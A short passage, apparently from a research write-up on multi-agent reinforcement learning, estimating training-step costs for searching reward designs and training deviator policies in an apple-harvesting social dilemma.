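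The total is about 148 million steps. Searching through 27 rewards, each with and without the agents' own apples, would take about 27 million with one run per version. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* used 90 million steps for a single stage of training with five seeds, or 18 million per seed. If each deviator needed that many, the deviators alone would take about 2.2 billion steps.

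A designer can often avoid most of this work by filling in the table first. In the exploitable example, the selfish policy gains 7 apples with a hybrid partner, and about eight episodes per policy would be enough to detect that gain for one trained pair. If the gain recurs in other runs, the designer already knows that an open system needs a different reward or enforced transfers, and can leave the deviators until after that change.
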